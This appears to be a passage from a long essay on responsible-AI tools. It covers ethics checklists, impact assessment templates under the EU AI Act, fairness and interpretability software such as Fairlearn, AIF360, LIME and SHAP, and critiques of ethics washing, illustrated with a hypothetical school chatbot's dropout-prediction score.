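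Adapting the list was a job in itself, with no clear owner. Participants mostly assigned it to product or project managers, who already handled compliance. Someone then had to turn broad items into tasks. One participant loved the question about power but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" Participants were also unsure who could judge whether an item was complete, or who would make the final launch decision. One wanted an adviser with the training to read a team's answers and the authority to approve them. Without such a person, the checklist fails the third test, however well the researchers word the items.

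The arguments over what to keep were useful, however. The manager who used Deon described going through an ethics checklist with the team at the start of a project, sometimes as part of a half-day opening meeting. When someone later asked why a model included race or gender, the team could point to that conversation and the reason they had agreed on. This is only one person's account, but it is a concrete example of a benefit from using a checklist that good intentions alone would not provide.

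Adaptation can also go wrong. One participant wanted to add the fairness items to existing privacy reviews because colleagues were tired of reviews, but the combined review can then miss fairness issues unrelated to privacy. Madaio and colleagues also cite a team that trimmed a documentation form to suit one dataset, then reused it for another that seemed similar but needed the missing sections. The order of the stages may cause trouble too. If the chatbot company builds on another firm's language model, it starts partway down the list and may be unable to answer the questions about training data.

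### A form for developers and compliance specialists

In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) developed an impact assessment form with 14 practitioners, mostly researchers, and six compliance experts. They based it on the EU AI Act, a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and an international standard for managing AI. The entries for the homework chatbot below are invented.

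| Section | What the team records | An entry for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Use and teams | The purpose, capability, domain, user and subject, then the components, data, testing and people involved | User: the school. Subject: the pupil |
| Risks | Risks from the technology, from people's dealings with it and to society, each with a likelihood and a level | Teachers expect less of pupils with high scores. Likelihood medium, level high |
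| Mitigation | Measures for each group of risks | Train tutors before they can see any scores |
| Benefits | Gains for users, organisations and society | Tutors reach struggling pupils a term sooner |
| Governance | How to report a problem and who is responsible | An address for complaints that parents can find |

The template's first row is useful because it distinguishes the user, who deploys and manages the system, from the subject, whom the system affects. The chatbot team probably calls pupils its users because they type the messages. But the school uses the dropout score, so for that score the school is the user and the pupils are the subjects. Homework help and dropout prediction are different uses of the product, and a team that had to describe dropout prediction separately might find it harder to defend.

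Practitioners fill in the template by responding to 32 prompts about the system. Bogucka and colleagues tried this with two people who had worked on a meeting assistant app, and arranged the answers into a report themselves. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts then compared the report with a plainer one that had much the same content. They rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope, and both reports as easy to use. One practitioner said that the references to specific parts of the EU AI Act were enough to show that the meeting app was high-risk.

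That is encouraging, because a reader drew a conclusion that could affect the product. But these readers were judging a finished report, and the study did not test whether a team that fills in the template finds more risks than it otherwise would. The paper also describes the eight practitioners as new to the project, yet the ages, specialities and years of experience it lists for them almost exactly match those of eight co-designers. If they were the same people, they were partly rating their own work.

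Bogucka and colleagues warn that staff may understate problems because they are afraid to report them. A form can also go out of date. One compliance expert cited a national system for estimating people's job prospects, which became unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic, a situation its stated limitations had not covered. The expert wanted teams to redo the assessment whenever circumstances change.

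Six participants wanted software to help fill in the form, and some of the same researchers have proposed a system in which a language model suggests further risks and drafts the report for experts to review. This could help a team that is short of ideas, but it could also defeat the purpose of the form. Bogucka and colleagues think people learn to see a system differently by working through the template, so a team that only approves a machine's draft might produce an excellent record without learning anything.

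### Three items for the school chatbot

The chatbot team could write three items of its own, each worded so that an outsider can verify it:

1. The data scientist has compared how often the score wrongly flags pupils who get free school meals with how often it wrongly flags other pupils, and has attached the results.
2. In the past month, a named engineer has switched off the score for a test school, and the homework help kept working.
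3. The team has asked at least five young people who nearly left school early whether teachers should see such a score, and has recorded their answers and what changed as a result.

Comparing wrong flags would reveal a gap between poorer and richer pupils that an overall accuracy figure would hide, but it would miss groups that nobody thought to list, such as pupils who look after a sick parent. There is also no limit on how large the gap can be, so the data scientist could attach an alarming result and still tick the box.

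Testing the off switch would show whether it exists only in a design document. It would not help the company decide when to use the switch. If teachers slowly come to expect less of certain pupils, there may never be an obvious moment to turn the system off.

The interviews are the most likely of the three to turn up something new, and they would show whether a team had consulted only headteachers. But the company could choose five young people who are likely to agree with it, or hear five objections and still write "no change".

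These items will have force only if the company has a rule to withhold the score until someone outside the product team has read the attachments and signed. A product manager with a launch date to meet is the wrong person to sign. One participant in the 2020 study said that companies reward product managers in ways that encourage them to look as though they have done the right thing.

### Forms under the EU AI Act

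Leaving a form blank can have legal consequences. Under the EU AI Act, companies must work out which risk category their systems belong to, and high-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. The category depends on the specific use, as Bogucka and colleagues explain, so the dropout score could be high-risk even if homework help were not. Public bodies and some private organisations must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. If the score falls into that category, a state school that buys the chatbot may have to complete its own form, and will need information from the company to do so.

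The Act came into force in August 2024, but a later amendment postponed its high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, companies that fill in these forms are mostly preparing for duties that do not yet apply.

A form designed for legal compliance can lead people to do only what the law demands. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to avoid this. British academics and an Italian AI company spent about a year and a half building a free web-based kit, mainly for product managers. They wanted it to help companies comply with the EU AI Act and to bring in feminist, anti-racist and disability scholarship on who benefits from a technology and who is harmed by it.

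The kit's tasks are grouped into seven areas, such as data governance and stakeholder engagement. Each task comes with an explanation of how it relates to the Act, step-by-step guidance and optional further material, so users can tell what the law requires from what the designers recommend. The designers included consultation with affected people and environmental impact, though the Act requires neither. They also made clear that a team may decide not to use AI at all. Users type their answers into a workbook and can download the whole record for an auditor.

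The designers first planned not to let users mark tasks as complete, because they did not think that responsible development is ever finished. But a kit that feels impossible to finish is daunting, and the company's staff had deadlines to plan around. They settled on using colours to show progress, without tick marks or percentages.

In trials with 74 people, several users still wanted to know whether completing every task would make them fully compliant, and the designers had to add a section on what to expect. Companies can reasonably want to know this, but compliance is a different concern from whether a pupil might come to harm, and a legal deadline makes it easy to focus on compliance instead. The trials covered usability and how the kit might fit into daily work. Hollanek and colleagues leave testing its effectiveness to future work.

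Their kit at least has a plan for upkeep, which Ethical OS seems to lack. A consulting firm that bought the Italian company maintains the free version and funds it by selling customised copies to clients. The postponed dates show why someone needs to keep a kit tied to a law up to date.

### Box-ticking

The usual complaint about these forms is that people tick the boxes and change nothing. Practitioners in the 2020 study had seen this happen with software security, where teams completed a compliance list and wrongly assumed they were safe. One distrusted checklists in general and thought that highly procedural methods lead to a procedural understanding of fairness. The industry team behind the EU kit adds that people bypass checklists because compliance experts often write them in language other departments can't understand.

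The best argument for requiring a checklist is that it reaches engineers who would never sign up for a workshop, whereas voluntary exercises mostly reach people who already care. One participant told Madaio and colleagues about a company that had introduced accessibility checks, which test whether disabled people can use a product. For a while teams would not delay a release over a failed check, but now they "definitely block shipping". The participant also said that the list made matters clear even when only one person wanted a review. This is the strongest evidence in either study that a checklist can come to stop a release, but it is one person's recollection. Checking that a screen reader works is also usually easier than checking that a dropout score is fair.

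Practitioners disagree about making checklists compulsory. The manager who had used Deon preferred a "grassroots" approach, in which data scientists use the list to force a conversation with decision-makers. In this manager's view, a list that a compliance officer imposes on every project becomes "busywork", and a checklist only helps people who engage with it in good faith. But the product manager quoted earlier had seen unofficial work disappear whenever a team was busy, even among people who cared.

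Both probably describe real failures, but the failures are not equally bad. A colleague can still read a badly completed compulsory form and object, whereas an abandoned voluntary exercise leaves nothing to inspect. That advantage shrinks if people fill in the form after the decisions are made, as some who don't already promote responsible AI do. A company can make this harder by requiring the form before it approves the design, asking for evidence with each answer and having someone outside the team read it while the product can still change.

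## Fairness and interpretability software

Fairness software can compare how often the score wrongly flags different groups of pupils. One of the chatbot team's checklist items requires the data scientist to make this comparison between pupils who get free school meals and those who don't.

The idea behind such software is that engineers cannot act on an ethical worry until someone has turned it into a measurement. If a test shows that the score misses half of the early leavers among poorer pupils, the data scientist can look for the fault and repeat the test next month to check whether the repair worked. Measurement can also reveal faults in the data that discussion would miss because nobody in the room knows about them.

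### Comparing groups

Fairlearn began at Microsoft in 2018 and became an independent open-source project in 2021. It mostly deals with two types of harm, according to Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023). Allocation harms occur when a system gives out opportunities or resources unfairly, such as when software recommending patients for extra care selects Black patients less often than equally ill white patients. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for one group, such as when image software makes more errors on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin.

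The user gives Fairlearn each person's actual outcome, the model's prediction for that person and the group the person belongs to. Fairlearn then calculates the same measure for each group and reports the difference or ratio between the results.

The hard part is choosing the measure. IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) had 71 of them at its release, according to Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, who say that no single one is best in every context. They also cite a proof that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Three common definitions are enough for the dropout score:

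- Under demographic parity, the model flags the same share of each group. AIF360 calls the gap between those shares the statistical parity difference.
- Under equal opportunity, the model finds the same share of the real early leavers in each group. This share is the true positive rate.
- Equalised odds adds a condition to equal opportunity: the model must also wrongly flag the same share of the pupils who stay.

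Both packages also include algorithms for narrowing a gap between groups. Some change the data before training, for example by giving certain records more weight. Others limit the gap during training or adjust the finished model's results, perhaps with a separate cut-off for each group. Bellamy and colleagues tried several of these on standard datasets. On US census income data, reweighting the records improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. Changing borderline results in favour of the disadvantaged group improved fairness considerably but made the model much less accurate.

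### The dropout score in numbers

Suppose the company tests its score on 1,000 former pupils and knows which of them left school early. Pupils in group B got free school meals, and those in group A did not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 800 | 200 |
| Pupils who left early | 80 | 40 |
| Pupils the model flags | 96 | 32 |
| Flagged pupils who left early | 64 | 20 |
| Flagged pupils who stayed | 32 | 12 |
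| Share of all pupils flagged | 12% | 16% |
| Share of early leavers found | 80% | 50% |
| Share of stayers wrongly flagged | 4.4% | 7.5% |

The model is right about 920 of the 1,000 pupils, so the sales department can truthfully advertise 92% accuracy.

The statistical parity difference is four percentage points, because the model flags 16% of group B and 12% of group A. By this measure, poorer pupils get slightly more attention. But they also left early at twice the rate, so a good model should flag more of them. The equal opportunity difference is 30 points, so if a flag brings help, four in five of the group A pupils who need help get it, compared with only half of those in group B.

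The comparison on the team's checklist gives a third result, a gap of about three points, because the model wrongly flags 4.4% of stayers in group A and 7.5% in group B. A data scientist who calculated only this gap could attach the result and tick the box without noticing that the score misses half of the poorer early leavers.

The 30-point gap also depends on a setting in AIF360, which requires the user to say which result is favourable to the pupil. If flagged pupils get extra help, the flag is favourable and the gap is 30 points. If teachers expect less of flagged pupils, having no flag is favourable. The same measure then compares the shares of stayers whom the model correctly does not flag, which are 95.6% and 92.5%, so the gap shrinks to three points without any change to the model. To choose the setting, the team needs to know what teachers do when they see a flag, and the 1,000 records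 don't include that information.

The team could lower the cut-off for group B until the model flags 32 of the group's 40 early leavers, or 80%. This would add at least 12 flags, raising the share of group B flagged to at least 22% and widening the gap in flag rates from four points to ten or more. Lowering the cut-off for everyone might narrow both gaps but would wrongly flag many more pupils. Separate cut-offs also mean that two pupils with the same score may get different treatment because one gets free meals. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, cite critics who regard this as direct discrimination.

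The results in the table cannot settle whether teachers should see the score at all. Even if a better model found 80% of early leavers in both groups, teachers might still give up on everyone it flags. Fairlearn's makers accept this limit. Weerts and colleagues write that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system, and that a fairness assessment may sometimes lead a practitioner to argue against using it.

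### Explaining a single prediction

Group comparisons can't show why a particular pupil got a high score. For the girl whose term in hospital looked like truancy, someone has to examine her own record.

Google's What-If Tool lets a user do this interactively by selecting a person, editing one of the inputs and running the model again. The data scientist could reduce the girl's absences from fifty days to five and see how far her score falls. The tool can also find the most similar person who got the opposite result. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a researcher who edited inputs to a model already in use and saw that one of them never affected the prediction. A bug that no Consequence Scanning meeting would have found had kept that input from reaching the live model for some time.

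The tool can also set the cut-off automatically once the user enters how much worse one kind of error is than the other. For the dropout score, someone would have to make a moral judgement about how many wrongly flagged pupils are as bad as one missed early leaver.

LIME explains a prediction by testing what happens to slightly altered copies of the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

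1. Take one prediction, such as a model's verdict that a message is about atheism.
2. Make many copies of the message, each with some words removed.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give more weight to the copies closest to the original.
5. Fit a simple formula, using only a few words, that roughly reproduces the model's results for those copies.

The formula shows which words pushed the verdict one way or the other. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to a model that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. In the post they examined, LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message header. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing that word belonged to the atheism group. The model had learned a quirk of its data, so despite its high accuracy it would probably fail on other data.

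LIME's simple formula applies only near the case being explained. If the model's behavior is complicated even there, the formula may describe it poorly.

SHAP divides a prediction among a model's inputs using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average prediction and reveal the inputs one at a time, recording how much each changes the result. An input's effect can depend on the order, so SHAP averages that effect over every possible order.

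For example, suppose the average dropout score is 12%. For one pupil, the expected score is 30% if only the absences are known, 18% if only the missed homework is known, and 50% if both are known.

| Order | Points from absences | Points from missed homework |
|---|---|---|
| Absences first | 18 | 20 |
| Missed homework first | 32 | 6 |
| Average | 25 | 13 |

The contributions add up to the pupil's score: 12 + 25 + 13 = 50. Ten inputs would have more than 3.6 million orders, so in practice the software usually estimates the average. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

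- The contributions add up exactly to the prediction.
- A missing input gets no credit.
- An input's credit never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

LIME's usual settings can break the first or third condition.

The 25 points for absences show how the model calculated the pupil's score. They are not evidence that better attendance would keep her in school. They would still help her, because a tutor who saw that absences made up half of her score would know that she had been in hospital.

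### How the software differs from reflection kits

The table sets the software beside reflection kits such as Ethical OS and Consequence Scanning.

| | Reflection kits | Fairness and interpretability software |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An idea, a sketch or a planned feature | A trained model and data about people |
| User | Anyone on the team | Usually a data scientist or engineer |
| Stage | From the first idea onwards | Once there is a model to test |
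| Output | Worries, proposed changes and sometimes named owners | Error rates, charts and sometimes an adjusted model |
| A question it helps to answer | Should teachers see a dropout score? | Which early leavers does the score miss? |

Wexler and colleagues first intended their software for journalists, activists and civil society groups, but after trials they restricted the audience to people with some experience of machine learning. They did so because users need a trained model and a dataset, which a parent who suspects that the dropout score is unfair, for example, does not have.

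The timing matters more, because by the time the chatbot company has a model to test, it has already decided to predict which pupils will leave, collected their records and paid someone to build the score. If the test then goes badly, the company is more likely to change the cut-off than to end the project. A team can discuss on the project's first afternoon whether to predict dropout at all.

This software does, however, act more directly on the product than a workshop, after which someone still has to turn the concerns raised into code changes. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) points out that Fairlearn produces nothing for the public to read but helps practitioners change the system itself.

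The software also depends on decisions that a reflection exercise can help with, such as which groups to compare. It can compare only groups that the school's records identify. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports that IBM recommends AIF360 only for allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes, such as race or sex. The dropout score is a risk assessment, so AIF360 suits it if the school has reliable data on the groups. AIF360 doesn't address the worry that teachers will give up on some pupils, because that concerns what teachers do after the model produces the score.

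### What people do with the results

These packages produce precise numbers and attractive charts, which people can easily trust too much. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. The participants examined a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Five had SHAP's charts, and six had charts from a simpler type of model that is easier to read directly.

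The researchers had tampered with the data, for instance by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a strange spike in the chart. Only four of the 11 participants showed any suspicion. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six common problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

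In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, some saw nonsensical charts that showed the least important inputs as the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others did but rated it about as ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents thought it was ready. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score in the charts that explained single predictions. People with more experience read the charts better and were less willing to use the model.

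This is good evidence that people can have an explanation and still miss a fault. It doesn't show that the charts made anyone more careless, because no group worked without them. The participants also had no stake in the model, and might have looked harder at one they had to answer for. In contrast, Ribeiro and colleagues found that LIME's explanations helped non-experts pick the more reliable of two models, though that may be easier than finding a hidden fault in one.

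Fairness software has a similar problem. In 2022, Balayn and colleagues had 30 machine learning practitioners plan a model to predict which patients would return to hospital, and interviewed them as they worked. Twenty already knew Fairlearn or AIF360. The other ten did the task, took a tutorial on one of the packages and then did a similar task.

The newcomers had not readily considered fairness in the first task, but after the tutorial they discussed whether the model's results might be unfair and how to fix them. Yet 12 of the 30 practitioners relied on the software uncritically. They applied every available measure without considering what it meant, and accepted the model once certain measures, often chosen arbitrarily, reached particular values. Six of the ten newcomers did this, compared with two of the 11 most experienced users.

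On the dropout score, that habit would produce a long list of results that includes both a three-point gap and a 30-point gap, with no reason to prefer either. IBM encountered a milder version of this problem before release. Early designs of AIF360's online demonstration required users to choose a dataset, one or two characteristics such as race or sex, and one of up to five measures, and even people familiar with AI found this overwhelming. IBM simplified the demonstration, but a team working on its own model still has to choose.

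Balayn and colleagues saw no effect from the software on whether people considered harms beyond unfair results, such as whether the hospital should use a model at all. The newcomers' improvement may also be partly due to the interview, since one of them credited the discussion more than the software. Participants who had learned about fairness through researchers or colleagues from other fields chose measures that suited the case. A company that installs Fairlearn would therefore do well to have its data scientists debate the results with someone.

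Newer research suggests that the confusion has outlasted the growth in fairness testing since 2023. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and ordinary users misused or over-trusted interpretability tools. Balayn et al. (2025), in *Harmful Impacts of ML*, still found misconceptions about harms among developers, and no common standard for dealing with them. Boufaied (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners across 23 countries, who recognised that fairness mattered but had noticeable gaps in their knowledge and handled it inconsistently. In their August 2026 review, Deng and colleagues list misreading interpretability analyses among the remaining problems. Interviews like Boufaied's can show that people are still confused, but not whether they are less confused than in 2020. Repeating Kaur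 and colleagues' test with the same planted faults would better show whether confusion has fallen.

### Software for systems that write

Most of this software was designed for models that sort people or predict a number. The dropout model is one of these, and its predictions can later be checked against what happened. The chatbot's homework help is different because a reply can run to several paragraphs and there may be many good replies. LIME and SHAP explain numerical outputs, so someone has to score a reply before either tool can be applied to it.

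*LangFair* (2025) makes the same criticism of general fairness toolkits. Some of their measures can apply to language models, but the toolkits are not tailored to systems that generate text and depend heavily on context. The LangFair package calculates measures from a model's responses to prompts supplied by the user, so a team can test the model on the tasks it will be used for.

The chatbot team could take 300 questions pupils have typed, make copies that differ only in the pupil's name or dialect, and compare the replies. Someone would still have to decide what makes one reply worse than another. If two teachers marked each reply as helpful or unhelpful, the team could use the simple comparison between groups again, but the result would depend on the teachers' judgement.

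*Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) lists 62 open-source fairness projects for models ranging from traditional classifiers to large language models. Only 20 are actively maintained, so a team should check the date of a package's last update before relying on it.

Testing one reply at a time would also miss harm that builds up slowly. The chatbot uses data from each pupil's earlier sessions, and it might gradually give easier work to those who struggled in September. Each reply could look helpful while those pupils fell further behind. To find this, the team would have to think of the possibility first and then compare whole terms of work.

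## The objection that organisations, not missing tools, are the obstacle

Suppose the data scientist compares whole terms of work and finds that pupils who struggled in September have had easier homework ever since. She or he takes the finding to the product manager nine days before a new version goes out to schools. Whether anyone fixes the problem now depends on the release date, what the sales team has promised and how much the product manager minds being the person who delays the new version.

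Critics of toolkits think organisations cause most of the trouble, because practitioners often know enough already but lack the power to act on it. In their view, another kit won't help practitioners much, and it may do harm if it makes the company look as though it has dealt with the problem.

### What the kits leave out

Wong and colleagues make the most detailed case, based on the text of 27 kits they collected, mostly from technology companies. The three researchers each read a third of the kits and copied passages onto a shared online whiteboard, looking for how the makers described ethics, the people a system affects, the work a user would have to do and the organisation where they would do it. All three then sorted the passages into themes. This is a good way to find out what toolkit makers assume, but it can't show what teams do with a kit, because the researchers didn't watch anyone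 use one.

Their main finding is a mismatch between what toolkit makers say about ethics and the help their kits give. The makers of Fairlearn and of Microsoft's Community Jury call fairness "sociotechnical", meaning that it depends on people and institutions as well as code. Yet most of the kits support technical work by the people who build models. Several plug into particular programming systems, so a school counsellor who understood why pupils drop out could not use them.

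The makers also urge teams to consult outsiders, usually without explaining how. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, which the city government of San Francisco helped to make, recommends "power-aware" community engagement but gives no steps for it. Community Jury is something of an exception, since its instructions cover the moderator, the length of the session and the choice of jurors. In most of the kits, outsiders only supply or receive information and have no say in the design.

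Of the kits in the sample, only Design Ethically discusses moral theory, in a short overview of duty-based and results-based ethics. Other makers rely on outside authorities instead. Audit-AI, which measures discrimination in data and predictions, takes its definition of bias and its threshold for statistical significance from the practices of the US employment regulator. A company that used it to check a score predicting which pupils will drop out would be applying an American hiring standard to schoolchildren, perhaps without noticing that this was a moral choice. The Markkula kit, which offers six ethical lenses, would have been another clear exception, but it was not in the sample.

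The most damaging finding is that the makers of many kits expect better decisions to follow when one person reflects or a team talks. Deon's makers write of "developers that have influence over how data science gets done" and of provoking discussion among "good-faith actors". In its AI Ethics Cards, the design agency IDEO tells every team member to feel empowered to raise a "Pause flag". Raising a flag is useful if the manager wants to know about problems. Wong and colleagues point out that a person whose views differ from the team's may feel pressure to stay silent, and that few kits help with this. Design Ethically was the only kit with resources for organising at work.

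They want companies to keep using toolkits, but suggest adding support for professional networks, unions and walkouts, along with exercises such as power mapping, in which staff work out who can influence a decision. A power map would take the chatbot team an hour and might show that only the sales director can move the launch date, so arguing with the product manager would be a waste of time. Guidance on walkouts is less likely to catch on, since technology companies make so many of the kits.

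### A game about ethics in real work teams

Companies rarely let researchers watch their staff argue about ethics. Many teams were reluctant to give Widder and colleagues access for *Power and Play*, so the researchers had teams play a card game and then asked the players how it compared with discussions at work.

In the game *What Could Go Wrong?*, one card names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, and players respond with cards such as "blind user" or "locusts". The group then discusses what could happen. The 16 players came from four existing groups. Two were teams at an American multinational, one building AI hardware that observes and assists factory workers and the other giving ethical guidance on the company's products. The third worked on algorithms at a European streaming company, and the fourth was a group of activists. Each group played for an hour and a half, and all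 but one player gave an interview afterwards.

The researchers studied what gives people a "license to critique", the sense that they may object. At work, much depended on "scope", meaning what the team regarded as its business. A worry could be correct and still be out of scope. One participant described a colleague who raised the climate impact of large language models without success, because staff had been told to use them. Engineers dismissed other worries as edge cases, and teams under time pressure preferred problems with a technical fix. If a chatbot engineer says that teachers may give up on high-scoring pupils, a colleague can truthfully reply that teaching is the schools' responsibility, which ends the discussion without anyone having to defend the score.

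Who was present also affected how freely people spoke. One woman had heard that she was "too negative at work" and was saving her disagreements for the subjects she cared about most. She also tended to doubt herself when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong. Others spoke more freely in the game because their boss was absent and nothing they said would affect their pay. Only one team played with its manager, and its members said they did not censor themselves. That team's job was ethics, though, so its experience may not apply to engineers whose manager has a product to ship.

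The game did get people to talk more openly. A card reading "Random Crashes" led one man to reveal that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told his teammates, even though they built physical systems and often discussed safety with him.

Participants doubted that such openness would carry over to their own products. One, who had taken part in ethics training based on invented cases, said, "The minute you start talking about their projects, you see a very different behavior." People became defensive and stopped listing what could go wrong. Widder and colleagues conclude that games are unlikely to change products directly, because people speak freely in them only when what they say has no consequences. They think the game is more promising as a way to find allies. One player learned "who my allies are in this fight", and colleagues who know they agree can later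 object together.

The argument is persuasive for games about other people's technology but weaker against Consequence Scanning, which starts with the team's own product and ends with named people taking on tasks. Widder and colleagues did not follow the teams back to work, so the pessimism about changing products and the hope of finding allies both rest on what people said soon after playing. All the groups had discussed AI ethics before, and a team that had not might find the game more revealing or more annoying.

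### Ethics washing

A company can also benefit from a kit without acting on the findings. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines ethics washing as "adopting the language of ethics to diminish public scrutiny" and to avoid regulation that would force real concessions. Accusing a company of ethics washing is a stronger charge than saying an exercise changed nothing, because it includes a motive.

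The evidence for that motive comes from people close to the industry. The same paper cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley whose researchers routinely heard speakers at ethics events present ethics as self-regulation that would keep the government away. It also cites Rodrigo Ochigame, who worked in an AI ethics group at MIT and wrote in 2019 that talk of "ethical AI" served an industry effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. These accounts show that some people in the industry reason this way, but not how many companies adopt a kit for that reason. Motives may also differ within a company, with staff who are sincere about ethics and a communications department that is cynical about it.

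*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes ethics washing as turning ethics into "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint", while product plans and release dates still determine the real decisions. An outsider can look for a constraint more easily than for a motive. If the chatbot company's brochure mentions an ethics workshop, a headteacher could ask what the company changed afterwards and who could have stopped the launch. A company with no answer may not be deceiving anyone deliberately, but the workshop gives the headteacher no reason to trust the score.

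Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2022) warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics and moral philosophy because companies misuse them. Moral philosophy doesn't favour self-regulation over law, and people can use it to compare the two. A team that works honestly through the Markkula lens on rights, for example, might decide that governments should ban dropout scores for children. The charge of ethics washing is therefore a criticism of how a company uses a kit, and doesn't settle whether the kit's questions are good.

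### What 161 studies found at work

The review by Deng and colleagues is broader than any single study of a game or a set of documents, and some of its findings are encouraging. The table lists the changes they describe in four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Earlier studies, to about 2022 | Studies since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for unfair results | Individuals found problems by chance, or reacted to a public incident | Many practitioners have in-house procedures, and some teams start at the planning stage |
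| Explaining models | Staff improvised without clear guidance | Some companies set explicit goals and run internal audits |
| Documentation | Often missing or piecemeal | Often the job of designated staff |
| Fairness and interpretability software | Few practitioners knew it | Practitioners use it in daily work and adapt it |

Companies have also created jobs for responsible AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some have turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists, or set up committees to oversee the work. Practitioners have adopted published guidance, such as Google's handbook for designing AI products and the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

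More than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest to the most recent, report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams are understaffed and have to fit their tests into schedules that product teams set. Managers resist when the work costs money or would delay a launch. Practitioners take on work outside their roles to fill the gaps, and some burn out. Startups, which may be fighting to survive, have the most difficulty.

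More than 100 papers also report that the tools are too general. In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe, companies struggled to apply published guidelines because the guidelines didn't match the stages of their own development work. Many tools test a finished model's output but offer little help with the earlier choice of problem and data. Practitioners who build chatbots want to test whole conversations, while those in education need to check how a system treats pupils from different backgrounds. The homework chatbot's team would need to do both. Only 19 of the papers propose something designed for a particular application, field or stage of work.

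These two complaints overlap. More than 120 of the 161 papers report low priority and more than 100 report tools that are too general, so at least 60 must report both. The review therefore offers little support for the view that organisations are the obstacle and the tools are fine. It does support the critics' claim that a shortage of tools was not the main problem. If it had been, complaints about priority should have faded as tools became much more common after 2023, but they continued into 2025.

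The counts are of papers, so a paper in which a few people complain about priorities counts the same as one in which everybody does. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 papers, and people who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably work on it and want a bigger budget. The review's nine authors have all published studies of the kind they were reviewing, and five work at Microsoft, which makes several of the tools.

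The coverage is also narrow. Most participants were in the US or Europe, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. The review's figures for the share of papers with American participants are inconsistent, at about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. The search stopped in August 2025. Most of the studies are about older kinds of model that sort or predict, so they are a better guide to the team behind the dropout score than to the team behind the homework help. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and the stakes may create different problems.

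### Replies from the makers and others

Toolkit makers have known about the problem of power for years. Drinkwater's answer, offered through the Ethical Explorer field guide, is to help employees persuade their colleagues. Artefact, the design firm that turned Ethical OS into Ethical Explorer, concedes in *Omidyar Network* that starting conversations about ethics with peers is hard, but still expects users to "ignite positive change through dialogue".

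In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, appeals to customer trust, reputation and future legal costs were among the main ways practitioners won support from leaders. But many practitioners thought that arguments from profit tended to produce surface-level compliance. A specific request from a customer seems to work better. In two studies, work on explaining models gained support once customers asked for it. Someone on the chatbot team may therefore get further with an email from a headteacher who wants to know why a pupil scored high than with a general argument about reputation. This evidence modestly supports persuasion, except where the customer likes the harmful feature.

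Another answer is to change what companies reward, and Vallor proposes credit in performance reviews. Vallor and Green, in *Best Ethical Practices in Technology*, add that companies should make clear who is responsible for each ethical risk, because when many people share a job, nobody may feel obliged to act. Both proposals fit what people told Widder and colleagues. The woman who held back her disagreements was trying to be a "team player", and a review that gave credit for objections would give her a reason to voice them. One man on her team thought ethics was a job for a specialist committee and a designated colleague.

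The nearest evidence is about documentation. Deng and colleagues report that careful records of how a model performs now count towards some practitioners' performance targets, and that this keeps them doing a laborious task. Credit can therefore get documentation done, but it is less certain that it can also get people to raise risks that threaten their manager's plans.

Performance credit also requires leaders who want to give it. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *5 steps for making tech ethics work for your company* starts with senior leaders, who must commit money and learn the basics before the company asks anything of other staff. Flahaux and colleagues use the same order in their handbook. The advice is sensible, but it implies that the critics are largely right, because an engineer whose chief executive isn't interested can't carry out the first step.

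A more modest defence is that even a weak tool may help an employee raise a concern. Practitioners who helped to design the 2020 fairness checklist hoped it would let them raise concerns without looking like troublemakers. For example, a data scientist who thinks a system is unfair to poor children can point to a checklist item instead of accusing colleagues of unfairness.

A list can also make the concerns it leaves out look illegitimate. *Power and Play* calls this "discursive closure", a term borrowed from research on environmental standards. People write a standard with past problems in mind, a company builds it into its routine, and anything missing from it starts to seem like someone else's responsibility. An employee of the streaming company described in-house tools that focused on narrow questions, such as whether a system used protected demographic data, and covered less about its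 effects on society. *Power and Play* also cites a satirical paper about an imaginary system that is fair, accountable and transparent, and that turns old people into "high-nutrient slurry".

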